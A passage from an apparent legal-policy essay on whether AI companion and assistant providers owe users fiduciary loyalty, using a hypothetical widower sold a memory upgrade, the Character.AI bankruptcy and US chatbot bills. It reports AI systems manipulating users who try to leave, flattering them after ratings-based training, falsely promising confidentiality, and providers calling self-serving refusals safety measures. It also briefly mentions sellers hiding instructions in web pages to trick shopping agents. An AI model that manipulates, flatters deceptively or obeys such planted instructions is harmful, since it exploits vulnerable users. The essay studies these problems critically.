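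Khan and Pozen also found the duties too vague. If a platform did not have to place users' interests above all others, they could not see what the word "fiduciary" added. Balkin answers that the law should fit the duties to each business and to what consumers reasonably expect of it, as it does for different professions. Dobkin (2018), in *Information Fiduciaries in Practice*, had tried to make the duties more specific by considering manipulation, discrimination, sharing with third parties and privacy policies. Even Tuch thinks their scope and strictness need more definition.

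Suppose the widower's companion offers him a paid upgrade to its memory on the anniversary of his wife's death. The deployer is using something he confided to sell to him when he is vulnerable, and it profits from the sale. Under Balkin's definition, this is manipulation only if it leaves him worse off. That depends on how much the feature is worth to a lonely man, and a court would need more guidance than Balkin gives to judge this.

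Pozen also worried about enforcement. He wanted the American states and the federal government to enforce their many existing laws against unfair and deceptive business practices more vigorously. He thought the grand bargain would weaken enforcement by overriding state privacy laws, because state attorneys general had played an important part in it. In his 2020 essay, Balkin asks more of the companies. US law shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post, and he would give them this immunity only if they accepted fiduciary duties. They would also have to let other applications that accepted the same duties connect to theirs, and let regulators inspect their algorithms.

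Inspection would help uncover practices that no single user could detect. The threat of losing immunity would be serious for a social network but probably less so for the provider of an AI companion, because the companion's replies come from the provider's own system, not from other users.

Khan and Pozen's broadest concern was that the proposal would "cannibalize rather than complement" stronger reforms, such as breaking up dominant companies. Pozen thought Mark Zuckerberg's interest in the idea should worry anyone who wanted to keep open the option of breaking up Facebook. Balkin replied that fiduciary duties were no substitute for competition law and that reformers needed both. He had already argued in 2018 that people would need protection whether there were twelve Facebooks or one.

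The market for AI companions supports Balkin on this last point. Most of the popular apps tested by De Freitas and colleagues manipulated users who tried to leave, so having a choice of providers had not protected them. But Khan and Pozen also predicted that politicians might pass a mild fiduciary law and then lose interest in anything stronger. Pozen conceded that the two kinds of reform could be combined in theory, but he had doubts about the practical politics.

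### Richards and Hartzog's duty of loyalty

The American privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a separate duty of loyalty within privacy law. Their *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) starts from self-dealing by companies, which control so much of what people see and click that exploiting those people has become a major part of the internet's business model. American privacy law relies heavily on "notice and choice", in which a company tells people what it will do with their data and they decide whether to accept. According to the summary on the Oxford Law Blogs (2020), Richards and Hartzog think this approach does not recognise the problems of profiling, nudging and manipulation, let alone regulate them effectively.

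For them, loyalty means promoting the best interests of the people who trust the company. The law would mainly prohibit technological design and data processing that conflicted with those interests "with respect to their exposure", meaning how people become vulnerable by revealing themselves to the company. This is stricter than a rule against con artists. It also covers product design, so a court could ask why a companion app makes it so hard to say goodbye. In written answers to the US Senate, Hartzog (2023) said the harms to users include notifications that break their attention and manipulation that subtly affects how they shop and vote.

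The duty would arise where a company invited trust, people became vulnerable by exposing themselves to it, and they actually trusted it. Because it requires actual trust, this proposal is closer to a relationship of influence than Balkin's is. Richards and Hartzog also consider rebuttable presumptions that certain activities are disloyal. Such a presumption about a sales practice could make the deployer defend the practice without the inquiry into the widower's own history that an undue influence claim requires.

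The reference to exposure limits the duty. The deployer would probably be disloyal if it used the widower's confidences to choose when to offer him paid features. He would have a weaker complaint if it offered an overpriced feature to every user on the same day, because the offer would have nothing to do with what he had revealed.

### Attempts to legislate

Politicians in both American parties took an interest in information fiduciaries after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Tuch quotes the Republican senator John Cornyn, who suggested in April 2018 that Congress might treat social media platforms this way. That December, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act, which would have made online service providers fiduciaries for their users. Pozen wrote on the legal blog Balkinization (2019) that the bill would put Balkin's scholarship into the US Code. The New York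 Privacy Act, introduced in the state's 2019–2020 session, also drew on the idea, but neither bill became law.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) lists several later bills that reflected fiduciary principles, including a new Data Care Act in 2021, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act in 2022, and bills in Massachusetts and New York. These bills also failed. Harold Feld noted in the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. He thought Balkin's idea was more valuable as a model for legislation.

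The European Union enacted something similar in its Data Governance Act of 2022, but only for data intermediaries, which help people control how others use their data. Benthall and Shekman regard these intermediaries as fiduciaries because the Act requires them to act in the best interests of the people they serve and to use the data they collect only for the intermediation service. These rules do not require social networks to be loyal to their own users.

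### Why the idea failed for platforms

Marks thinks the mistake was applying fiduciary reasoning to platforms, not the reasoning itself. In his view, platforms lacked three things that fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, meaningful delegation by users, and a vulnerability based on trust. A client who hires a solicitor to sell her house gives him a particular job and the authority to do it, and she is vulnerable because she relies on him to do it honestly. People open Facebook to look at photographs or pass the time. They may well be vulnerable to what the company does, but they have not asked it to manage anything for them.

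Khan and Pozen had made part of this case in 2019. They pointed out that doctors and lawyers need sensitive information to do their work, whereas Facebook does not need to track people across the internet to give them access to a communications network. Facebook has chosen to require the data in exchange for access, so on this account users no more entrust their data to Facebook than a shopper entrusts her cash to a shopkeeper. Khan and Pozen also cited surveys suggesting that over two-thirds of Facebook users did not know that it collected data to classify their interests and traits, and it is difficult for people to entrust a company with data they don't know it has.

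Balkin could answer that his theory concerns information, so the only task a user needs to give a company is looking after her data. This answer works for the cloud companies he also had in mind. Someone who stores her medical records and private letters online has given the storage company that task, and she relies on it not to read or sell them. The answer works less well for Facebook, which collects data mostly for its own purposes. Marks's criticism therefore seriously weakens the proposal, because Balkin called social media companies among the most important examples of the new information fiduciaries.

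The suggestion that Balkin overlooked these conditions is less fair. He wrote in 2014 that a company's duties should depend on the services it provided and the trust and dependence it created, not on its size. He added that a search function alone should not make an online application a fiduciary. Marks is partly applying Balkin's own test, which Balkin seems to have applied too generously to social media.

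Marks's explanation also accounts better for what the courts did than for what happened in Congress. A judge deciding whether a company is a fiduciary will look for the features of earlier fiduciary relationships or, in England, for an undertaking of loyalty. A legislature can impose a duty of loyalty without finding any of these, subject to the constitution. The Data Care Act could therefore have failed for ordinary political reasons even if platforms had met all three of Marks's conditions. The European law is some evidence in his favour, however, because data intermediaries have a defined purpose and people use them to manage their data.

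Marks believes AI systems marketed as advisers, therapists, agents and companions cultivate the features that platforms lacked. It would not be hard to show that the widower trusted his companion. It is less clear that he delegated anything to it, since he asked for its opinion about his savings but made every payment himself.

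## When an AI provider would owe its users loyalty, and what that would require

The widower would probably lose under the narrowest of the recent proposals, because he delegated nothing. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, proposes that Congress make the developers and deployers of AI agents fiduciaries for their users. An agent here carries out a task in several steps once the user has set the goal, for example by comparing hotels and paying for one. The company would owe loyalty only when its agent acted with authority the user had delegated, and only within the limits of that authority.

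Other writers would start the duty earlier, but they disagree about what starts it.

### When the duty begins

Loyalty in AI assistants began as a goal for designers. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) were concerned that assistants such as Siri and Alexa appeared to act for their users while serving the companies that built them. They called a system loyal to the degree that its designers minimised conflicts of interest, disclosed any that remained, and put users' interests first. They discussed market pressure, consumer protection law and new legislation as ways to encourage loyalty, but did not say when a company would already owe it to its users.

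Benthall and Shekman also left open whether the company has a fiduciary duty to its users. Assuming that it does, they turned fiduciary duties into a procedure for designers and auditors. The designer establishes the context in which the system will work, identifies the people it must serve and assesses their interests, combining those interests where they conflict. The designer then checks that the system serves those people and was built with enough care.

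*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives the most detailed test for when an AI provider would owe its users loyalty. It starts with three features of long-term use. The developer has continuing discretion over matters central to users' welfare, such as how the assistant behaves and what it remembers. Users cannot check these choices or protect themselves against them. Over time, they also come to rely on the developer's judgement, because they have confided in the assistant and adapted it to themselves.

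Lange also requires an undertaking to act for the user, because these features alone are not enough to make a developer a fiduciary. An employer, for example, has a good deal of discretion over its employees' interests without being their fiduciary. The developer makes this undertaking through the system's design rather than a contract. By building an assistant to express attentiveness, constancy and concern, it presents the assistant as acting for users and invites them to rely on it. The undertaking is stronger if the developer built the system for companionship or sensitive advice, designed it for long-term use, and encourages users to disclose a lot. Lange thinks a general assistant will ordinarily meet the test once someone has used it for months and given it personal instructions. If one company trains the model and another runs the app, each owes duties for what it controls.

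After *Hopcraft*, an English court would examine this undertaking closely. Unlike the car dealers, the companion tells the widower every evening that it cares about him, and a court could give that difference weight. But a company can express concern for a customer, as good hotels do, without promising to put his interests before its profits. Lange moves rather quickly from a design that expresses care to an undertaking of loyalty, and the deployer's lawyers would focus on that step.

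Marks relies on a wider set of facts: how the company markets the system, how it designs it, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. He accepts that a doctor bot is not a doctor and that users may reasonably expect less of it. He considers it new that a system's own words can help create a duty, which then falls on the deployer. He describes a spectrum that runs from systems that companies deliberately market for roles fiduciaries have traditionally filled to systems in which users see an authority the system never claimed. A system's place on the spectrum affects whether anyone owes a duty and who owes it.

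Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that when a company designs a conversational system to seem human and to act as an adviser, it takes on some of an adviser's responsibilities. He emphasizes the system's human-like presentation, while Balkin's theory rests more on the information a company holds.

Erickson argues that a duty of loyalty can fall on the companies that design and deploy an AI system, and that this is legally sufficient. This is his answer to the objection that the system is only a tool, like a hammer, and that nobody expects loyalty from a tool. He says a hammer manufacturer has no such duty because a hammer has one function, while a conversational system guides people through many parts of their lives and imitates the manner of someone who knows them.

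The tests give different results for the woman who has consulted her assistant for eight months about her debts, job and marriage. Lange would probably find a duty, and so would Erickson if the assistant behaves like a human adviser. For Marks, the result would depend on whether the provider marketed the assistant as a financial adviser or she began to treat a general assistant as one. The Stanford proposal would apply only if she let the assistant buy the planning service for her. That proposal clearly covers a shopping agent that works silently in the background, but Erickson's test hardly does, because the agent does not seem human.

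Much depends on whether a duty of loyalty requires that the user actually relied on the system. Before releasing a product, a company can know the product's purpose and how it was advertised, but not which customers will come to depend on it. A test based on design and marketing is therefore more useful for deciding how the company should train its model and sell its services. Actual reliance matters more when one person wants their money back. In such a case, Marks's test overlaps considerably with asking whether a relationship of influence existed.

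### Whether courts can impose it

Marks thinks American courts can start recognising AI providers as fiduciaries without waiting for legislation, because common-law judges have long identified fiduciary relationships in new settings by examining the facts. Genasci Smith and colleagues expect little from the common law because, in their view, agency requires the principal to directly control the agent's actions, and users do not have that control over a developer or deployer. They would model a statute on the American pension law of 1974, which makes an organisation a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. They would begin with sectors such as health care and finance.

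The two sides are partly discussing different doctrines, because agency is only one kind of fiduciary relationship. As Benthall and Shekman explain, courts may also impose fiduciary duties on someone who cultivates a relationship of trust, claims expertise, and gives advice to a person who trusts them completely. These duties don't require the person being advised to control what the adviser does, so the Stanford argument does not rule out Marks's approach. Adopting that approach would still be a big step for an American court, and a bigger one for an English court after *Hopcraft*.

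The better reason for legislation is that, in practice, users of shopping agents are unlikely to sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users cannot see an agent steering them towards a company's partners, and that each user typically loses little. Someone who paid £15 too much for a hotel room has little reason to go to court, even if the company has booked a million such rooms. The widower, by contrast, has lost £11,000 and has the messages as evidence. Courts could develop the duty in cases like his if he can establish an undertaking, but a duty on shopping agents would do little without a regulator to enforce it.

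### Eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or stop

Lange takes a rule for conflicts of interest from fiduciary law. A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if she can. If she cannot, she must neutralise it so that it does not shape her judgement, and if she cannot do that either, she must stop the activity. A provider may still make a profit under this rule, but it may not put its commercial interests above its users' interests when it decides how the system treats them.

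The rule is hardest to apply to training. Developers commonly train assistants on people's ratings, which encourages sycophancy, and may also train them on how long users stay or how much they spend. Lange sees no conflict in training on a measure that tracks users' benefit. Satisfaction is an imperfect measure of benefit, and a company that relies on it may at first simply be making a mistake. The company becomes disloyal if it learns that the measure is misleading and keeps it because correcting it would reduce engagement. A company that trains on retention or revenue has a conflict of interest from the start.

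Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media firm that claims to have made an honest mistake because its lawyers argue that engagement shows what users want. A court could respond with a "prudent user rule", based on the rule that trustees must invest prudently and informed by research on addiction and well-being. Under that rule, a company that treated engagement as a measure of users' interests would be negligent. The case for negligence becomes stronger as research accumulates. Sharma and colleagues, for example, found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with signs of risk. A provider that has read that study can hardly claim it had no reason to doubt customer satisfaction as a measure of users' interests.

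A deployer that retrained its companion on conversations that led to a purchase could eliminate the conflict by leaving purchases out of the training data. If it chose to neutralise the conflict instead, Lange would have it separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the companion's behaviour. Independent reviewers would examine the training, and the deployer would record the reasons for its decisions and make identifiable people answerable for them. American attorneys general asked for something similar in a December 2025 letter, which according to California Insider called on developers to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". The Pennsylvania Attorney General says the letter went to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Replika.

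Lange doubts that separating staff is enough. A financial adviser's commission is distinct from the advice she gives, so she can try to ignore it. When a company trains a model to keep people talking, the conflict of interest becomes part of what the model learns. Moving the engagement team to another building does not remove the conflict if the team's figures are still used in training. Lange concludes that a company must stop the conflicted activity if it cannot neutralise the conflict.

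This conclusion need not condemn every subscription business, though all of them gain when customers stay. Aguirre and colleagues hoped to avoid the conflict by tying revenue to people's use of an assistant rather than to what it did, for example by charging a subscription or including the assistant in the price of a phone. But they also suggested selling extra capabilities as in-app purchases, which is how the widower came to pay for his companion to have a better memory. Even a flat monthly fee gives the deployer a reason to keep him from leaving. Lange's rule is workable if it allows the deployer to have this interest but requires it to keep the interest out of decisions about the companion and not train the companion to serve it.

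Sponsored answers are easier to deal with because the company can refuse the sponsor's money. Marks would bar kickbacks, such as an outside firm paying the assistant's provider for each financial planning service it sells. Erickson would let the provider choose whether to disclose the conflict, eliminate it or decline to answer. In his example, a user asks about small-business loans on a platform that has taken money from payday lenders. The Stanford brief would require disclosure of any commercial relationship that could influence the agent, and would separately forbid steering that materially undermines the user's interests.

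Disclosing a conflict of interest does not neutralise it, since the payment can still shape the answer. Aguirre and colleagues predicted that companies would either hide disclosures in terms of service nobody reads or show so many that people dismissed them like cookie notices. The shopping experiments in which "Sponsored" labels made little difference support this prediction. To neutralise the conflict, the provider would have to ensure that the system choosing the recommendation did not know who had paid and had not been rewarded in training for paid choices. A provider that could not do this should stop recommending financial services.

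A provider cannot easily get rid of its interest in its own products. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Alexa for Shopping, an agent Amazon launched in May 2026 that uses a customer's shopping history and preferences to recommend products and make purchases. Amazon gains if customers stay in its app and buy from its advertising partners, and it does not tell them how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others. A loyal agent could still recommend an Amazon product, but only if the product did well on criteria that mattered to the customer. Otherwise it would resemble an agent that books an expensive hotel affiliated with its provider without mentioning a cheaper, better-reviewed one nearby.

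It would be simpler for the company that deploys the widower's companion to describe the memory upgrade on a pricing page, where he will see that a company is selling something, and stop the companion from raising the subject in their evening conversations. The company would probably sell fewer upgrades, and the drop would be a fair measure of how much the sales depended on his attachment.

### Why a breach needs no harm

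If the provider let the commission influence its recommendation, it was disloyal even if the financial planning service turns out to be excellent and the woman would have chosen it anyway. Lange compares this to a trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she personally profits. The trustee is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiaries were entitled to a judgement free of her own interest. The Stanford brief makes the same point with a lawyer who trades shares for her own gain using what she learned from a client, which is disloyal even if the client loses nothing.

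The rule is strict because a beneficiary rarely sees how the fiduciary reached a decision. If he had to prove that self-interest had changed the result, he would need evidence that only the fiduciary had. An AI system makes this problem worse, because each answer may look helpful on its own and the bias may show only across thousands of conversations. The woman's claim for undue influence, by contrast, would probably fail if she made an ordinary purchase at a fair price.

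A strict duty could also produce trivial claims. If a provider briefly uses a retention metric to train a model, millions of users may have a technical complaint but no loss. Lange avoids this problem by applying his duties to how a company organises itself, not to individual legal remedies, but a court could not avoid it. The English rule on fiduciaries' profits would help, since a provider that had earned commission would have to hand it over, while one that had gained nothing would pay little.

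A duty of loyalty would not help a user whom the deployer had harmed through ignorance. For this, Lange relies on a separate duty of care, which includes a duty to find out whether users are being harmed. The deployer has records of all the widower's conversations, and a month of them may reveal a pattern that he cannot see in any single one. If the deployer could have detected that isolated users were spending their savings and did not look, Lange would hold it in breach even if it could not have prevented the harm.

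But to protect people in this way, the company has to watch them more closely, which Lange acknowledges is itself a form of power. He would accept a system designed to keep conversations private, even if it made harm harder to detect, but not if the company chose it to avoid learning about harm. Because his judgment depends on the company's reasons, he wants the company to document them for outsiders to review.

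Companies may object that all this is infeasible, but Erickson replies that law firms and medical practices could once have said the same, and that the AI industry does not lack money. The comparison is limited, because a solicitor can ask each client what they want, while one model serves millions of people whose interests differ. Aguirre and colleagues admitted in 2020 that it would be hard to define a user's best interest in law. Benthall and Shekman narrow the task by asking only about a person's interests in the role at hand. This works well for someone buying a train ticket but badly for AI companions, which have no clearly limited role and which Lange thinks call for the most care.

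### Users who want flattery

Suppose the widower is tired of being corrected and tells his companion to agree with everything he says. Benthall and Shekman describe two legal models of loyalty that would treat this request differently. Under the obedience model, a fiduciary follows the beneficiary's directions. Under the best-interests model, which they prefer for AI, the fiduciary has more discretion but must use it for the beneficiary's good.

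Critics of fiduciary AI fear that the second model would lead to paternalism. A provider that had to serve users' best interests might refuse lawful requests or lecture people about their habits, and justify this as loyalty. Erickson thinks a fiduciary system could give advice on vaping to someone who asked for it and mention the risks, since it should act as an adviser and not as a moral authority. If a gambler showed clear signs of trouble, it could also suggest a helpline and still be willing to discuss gambling.

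Lange gives users a stronger protection. He imagines a developer who decides that people are better off with an assistant that resists their requests more often. The developer expects to lose business, announces the change in advance and explains it honestly, but the update overrides the settings of users who had chosen different behaviour. Lange considers this a breach of good faith even if the developer is right about what is good for them, because agreeing to use an assistant did not authorise the developer to impose its own view of how they should live. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests competently but bases her choices on her own ideology.

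Yet Lange also says that flattery breaches the duty of candour, which requires a fiduciary to tell the user what he needs to know to protect his interests. A warning at sign-up is not enough, because the user will forget it or assume that the present compliment is an exception. The two positions are compatible if the source of the flattery matters. If the companion flatters the widower because the deployer trained it on approval, the deployer is at fault and can correct the problem without his permission. If he asked for agreement himself, the deployer should mostly respect that choice but make sure the companion stays truthful about anything he may act on. It can praise his poems as much as he likes, but it should not tell him that he can afford the upgrade when he has just spent half his savings.

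Somebody still has to decide whether the widower is expressing a preference or has lost the ability to judge. Lange admits that the developer would decide this in practice, and suggests letting independent reviewers check the decision. Paternalism therefore remains a problem, though a smaller one than under a bare duty to serve users' best interests.

### Requests that endanger others

A loyal assistant might also harm other people while serving its user. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has arranged two dinners for the same evening, one with his wife for their twentieth anniversary and one with a visiting secretary-general. His assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Russell would have the assistant weigh the consequences for everyone, whereas Aguirre and colleagues would have it learn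 from the user how much weight he gives to other people, subject to a required minimum and some fixed ethical limits. They accept that people with bad intentions would still use AI to carry them out.

The minimum and the fixed limits mostly determine what the assistant should do here. If a man asks his assistant to find the new address of a former partner who has moved to get away from him, his own values can't guide the response. But his request doesn't create a conflict of loyalty, since loyalty has never obliged a lawyer to help a client commit a crime, as Erickson points out.

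A provider could misuse this exception by blocking a request because the answer would help a competitor, then calling the refusal a safety measure. Lange permits changes that protect third parties or prevent abuse, but only if safety is the provider's actual reason. He would also require the provider to disclose significant changes to the system, even those made for safety.

### Disclaimers and model specifications

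The deployer probably describes the companion as entertainment in its terms of service and denies advising anyone. Marks would not let such boilerplate remove the duty. He thinks a company that encourages users to trust it as they would a fiduciary, while disclaiming the responsibility, is engaging in the opportunism that fiduciary law exists to prevent. Lange similarly argues that a company can be bound by an undertaking it makes through design, even if it disavows that undertaking in its contract. Benthall and Shekman also think a user's consent is not enough to fulfil a fiduciary's duty. They observe that a system trained to maximise clicks can learn to present its choices in ways that obtain uninformed consent.

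A disclaimer should still matter if the company's conduct matches it. Suppose a general assistant tells a user who asks about pensions that it can explain the rules but cannot tell him what to buy, and then keeps to that. He may treat it as his financial adviser anyway, but he would be at the end of Marks's spectrum where users project authority onto the system. An English court, which looks for an undertaking, would have little reason to find one. The widower's case differs because the companion told him what to do with his savings, and a disclaimer he accepted a year earlier does not change what he could reasonably conclude from its replies.

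Some developers also publish model specifications, documents that set out how their models should behave. Suppose a developer writes in its specification that the model should care about users' long-term interests and never manipulate them. The widower's lawyers would call this an undertaking. The developer would reply that it had described a goal for the model and made no promise to him.

The developer has a reasonable case if the specification is the only evidence of an undertaking. Lange's test requires the user to rely on the undertaking, and few users read specifications. A specification may also direct the model to weigh users' interests against the law, other people's safety and the instructions of the business that deployed it, which falls well short of single-minded loyalty. Finally, the developer wrote the specification, but the widower's contract is with the deployer, which may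 have given the companion quite different instructions.

The document is more useful as evidence. If the developer trained the model to follow it, the caring manner the widower met was deliberate, which supports Lange's claim that a company makes its undertaking through design. If the deployer quoted it in advertising, it becomes part of the marketing that Marks would examine. A specific commitment, such as a rule that the model will not favour paid products, is much closer to a promise than a general hope that users will flourish. A court should be cautious about going further, because developers liable for every aspiration they published would publish fewer, and outsiders would find it harder to judge how the models ought to behave.

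### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows what happens to users' confidences when a provider runs out of money. Users created AI characters and talked to them, and active users averaged two hours a day, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. The company was losing $8–9 million a month when it filed in October 2026. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported on 2 December that the company had agreed to sell the app and business to a new company, Smirks and Pangs, in a deal worth about $32 million in all. Disney would pay $20 million for a technology licence. A judge has yet to approve either deal.

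The purchase contract filed in November listed users' chats among the assets, along with account details, advertising data and training data, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026). Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* quotes the company as saying that this "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". The company said the data would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, and that the buyer would receive no data from users under 18.

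The company had given users mixed messages about whether it would share their information. Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the company's privacy policy allowed it to disclose information in a sale of its assets, while its website stated that it did not sell personal information for money. A chatbot had apparently also told a user, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise."

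Marks's theory fits this promise of secrecy well, because a system's own words can help to create a duty of confidentiality that the deployer cannot cancel by pointing to its terms. For Lange, a company is not candid if its system expresses commitments that the company will not honour. Character.AI could reply that it never approved the sentence and that chatbots produce many others. That reply would be weak if such promises were common or easy to foresee, and a company that sells intimate conversation should expect its characters to promise secrecy. An English court would more readily find that the promise supports a duty to keep the chats confidential than a general duty of loyalty.

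Loyalty would not necessarily forbid the sale. If the company closed and deleted everything, people would lose characters they had talked to for years. Lange wants providers to preserve users' histories, in portable form where possible, and to give users notice and time before a significant change. Lange cites a study of the companion app Replika in which the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose roughly fivefold after an unannounced update. A buyer that keeps the service running on the same terms might therefore serve many users better than closure would.

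States have disputed the terms on which bankrupt companies transfer user data. In the bankruptcy of the genetic testing firm 23andMe, the judge approved a sale to a non-profit led by one of the firm's founders, which promised to improve the privacy policies and keep letting customers delete their data. KIOS's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe* (2025) quotes his view that this was a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense". Five states still opposed it. In the Character.AI case, 42 attorneys general objected that the contract would not oblige the buyer to follow the existing privacy policies or honour deletion requests after the sale, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Character.AI assured the buyer in the contract that users' consents allowed continued processing of the data for the same purposes. But that assurance protects the buyer,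 and it is not clear that a user could enforce it.

Lange's rule helps identify what a loyal provider would do. The company wants to raise money, and the conversations may increase the price. It could eliminate the conflict by transferring a person's chats only with that person's consent. When Barnes & Noble bought customer data from its bankrupt rival Borders, it objected to a similar proposal because consent "would destroy the value of the transaction", as Crowell & Moring recount. Some Character.AI users would also miss the request and lose their histories.

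The alternative is to neutralise the conflict through binding terms for the buyer and an independent check on the sale. The judge ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to examine the sale, but chose the narrower role proposed by the company over the broader one suggested by the states (Sullivan, 2026, *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy*). On 3 December the states and the ombudsman asked for another week before the sale hearing (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). Permission from each user seems better for the most intimate conversations, because people disclosed them to a character that seemed to be keeping them secret. Binding terms might be enough for the rest.

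If the sale goes ahead, the buyer would owe users loyalty under Marks's theory, as the new deployer, for as long as it runs the service. It is less clear that a buyer would owe them loyalty if it closed the app and used their conversations to train another product, because it would not have deployed anything to those users or cultivated their trust.

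## Loyalty duties in bills, statutes, lawsuits and tests of AI systems

American laws on chatbots mostly deal with warnings, children and users at risk of suicide, and leave open whose interests a chatbot should serve. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) covers 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three in Congress, and lists 16 state laws that governors have signed. It groups the provisions under headings such as disclosure, age checks, emotional design and data protection, but has no heading for loyalty. A federal bill about competition between online platforms does include a duty of that kind.

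### A duty of loyalty for shopping agents

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft Senator Mark Warner released in June, would let people appoint software to deal with large online platforms for them. This "custodial user agent" could shop, post or change settings wherever its user could, and platforms with more than 50 million American customers would have to give it access. Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, thinks truly independent agents could counterbalance the platforms by finding people the best deals and helping them avoid manipulative design.

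An agent with access to someone's accounts could also exploit that person, so the draft gives it duties. It may not manage the user's affairs in a way that benefits itself to the user's detriment, causes foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It may use personal data only for the task the user has delegated, never for advertising or profiling. A company could not remove these duties through its terms of service or with the user's consent. According to *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a short summary of the draft by the Office of Senator Mark Warner, agents would act "with a duty of loyalty to their user".

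That description is mostly fair, but the duty is weaker than a solicitor's because self-serving conduct breaches it only if the user suffers. Suppose the woman lets her assistant buy the financial planning service on a large platform. The price is fair, but the assistant's provider takes a commission on the sale. A solicitor who took such a commission without her informed consent would have to hand it over. Under the draft, she would probably have to argue that she reasonably expected her assistant not to earn one.

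The draft also leaves a gap because it forbids conduct that benefits the agent, which it defines as software, while any commission goes to the company that provides the software. The company itself must take reasonable measures to keep its agents compliant, but for enforcement, the draft attributes the agents' violations to the company only if they form a pattern or practice. A judge might well decide that a benefit to the company counts as a benefit to the agent, but it would be safer for Congress to name the company in the prohibition.

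Like the proposal from Stanford HAI, the bill applies only when a user delegates to the AI, so it would not cover the widower's companion. But someone who ran a shopping agent on his own computer would count as its provider and would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

The FTC would enforce the duties and could remove a company from the register. When setting a fine, it would count each affected user as a separate violation. This method suits cases involving shopping agents, because each user may lose too little to sue. How a user would get her money back is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, describes an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" that books one far more expensive than the user expected. The bill does not settle who bears the loss. Sellers might also hide instructions in their web pages to trick agents into buying. This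 would harm the user without benefiting the agent's provider, so it is a failure of care more than of loyalty.

Warner formally introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. The U.S. Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and it has not become law.

### Limits on data, advertising and claims

Three American advocacy groups, two for consumers and privacy and one for children, propose regulating chatbots as products. In January they published a model text for legislators to adapt, the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026). They compare a harmful chatbot to a faulty airbag, whose maker is responsible for the injuries it causes. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version, the *People-First Chatbot Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 9 July, but it is also still a proposal.

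The operative clauses of both texts forbid particular practices but impose no general duty of loyalty. A provider may not sell people's chats or use them to choose or tailor advertisements. It may use a profile of someone's personality only as needed to fulfill that person's request.

These limits would help the woman more than the widower. If an outside firm paid her assistant's provider to promote its planning service, and the provider used her conversations about debt to decide to show her the promotion, the provider would break the rule even if the service were good. But both texts define an advertisement as a promotion displayed in exchange for payment or something else of value. The memory upgrade is the deployer's own product, so nobody paid for its promotion, and the companion could apparently keep recommending it. The widower would have a better argument if the deployer had classified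 him as lonely and used that label to time its offers, because the limits on profiling apply even without a sponsor.

Both texts also restrict claims that encourage trust. A provider could not represent that chats are confidential, or imply that its chatbot's answers are equivalent to those of a licensed therapist, a lawyer or a "certified financial fiduciary or planner". Marks would treat such claims as reasons to hold a company to a fiduciary's duties, whereas the bills would require the company to stop making them. If a character has already promised a user secrecy, the user would rather have the promise kept, so a ban is a poor substitute for a duty of confidentiality. A state could have both, however. The model text preserves every existing right and "presumption" available in equity, which would leave the law of undue influence intact.

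The federal bill would require providers to assess their chatbots each month for the risk of emotional dependence and compulsive use, using measures chosen by the FTC, and to publish information about the results at least quarterly. For users under 18, providers would also have to switch off any feature that created an unreasonable risk of emotional dependence or compulsive use. A child who became emotionally dependent because a provider broke this rule could recover at least $100,000 in addition to actual losses.

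For adults, the federal bill would require the provider to measure the risk but not to remove the cause. The measurements could still matter in a claim like the widower's, because a deployer that had found growing dependence in its monthly assessments of its companion would struggle to argue that it could not have known.

The most far-reaching clauses in both texts make a provider liable to an injured user even if it took all reasonable care. The federal text covers any "injury in fact caused through the use" of a chatbot. American courts often accept a loss of money as an injury in fact, so a user in the widower's position could try to recover his spending without first proving a relationship of influence. The deployer would reply that he suffered no injury because he got what he chose to buy at the price on the screen. The court would then have to decide whether he had really chosen it,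 much as it would in a claim of undue influence.

### Laws on companions and manipulation

New York and California already regulate AI companions. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and applies to operators of systems that simulate a sustained human relationship. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce the law.

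California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure. Operators must disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human. If they know a user is a child, they must also give reminders every three hours and take measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier version of the bill that would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use.

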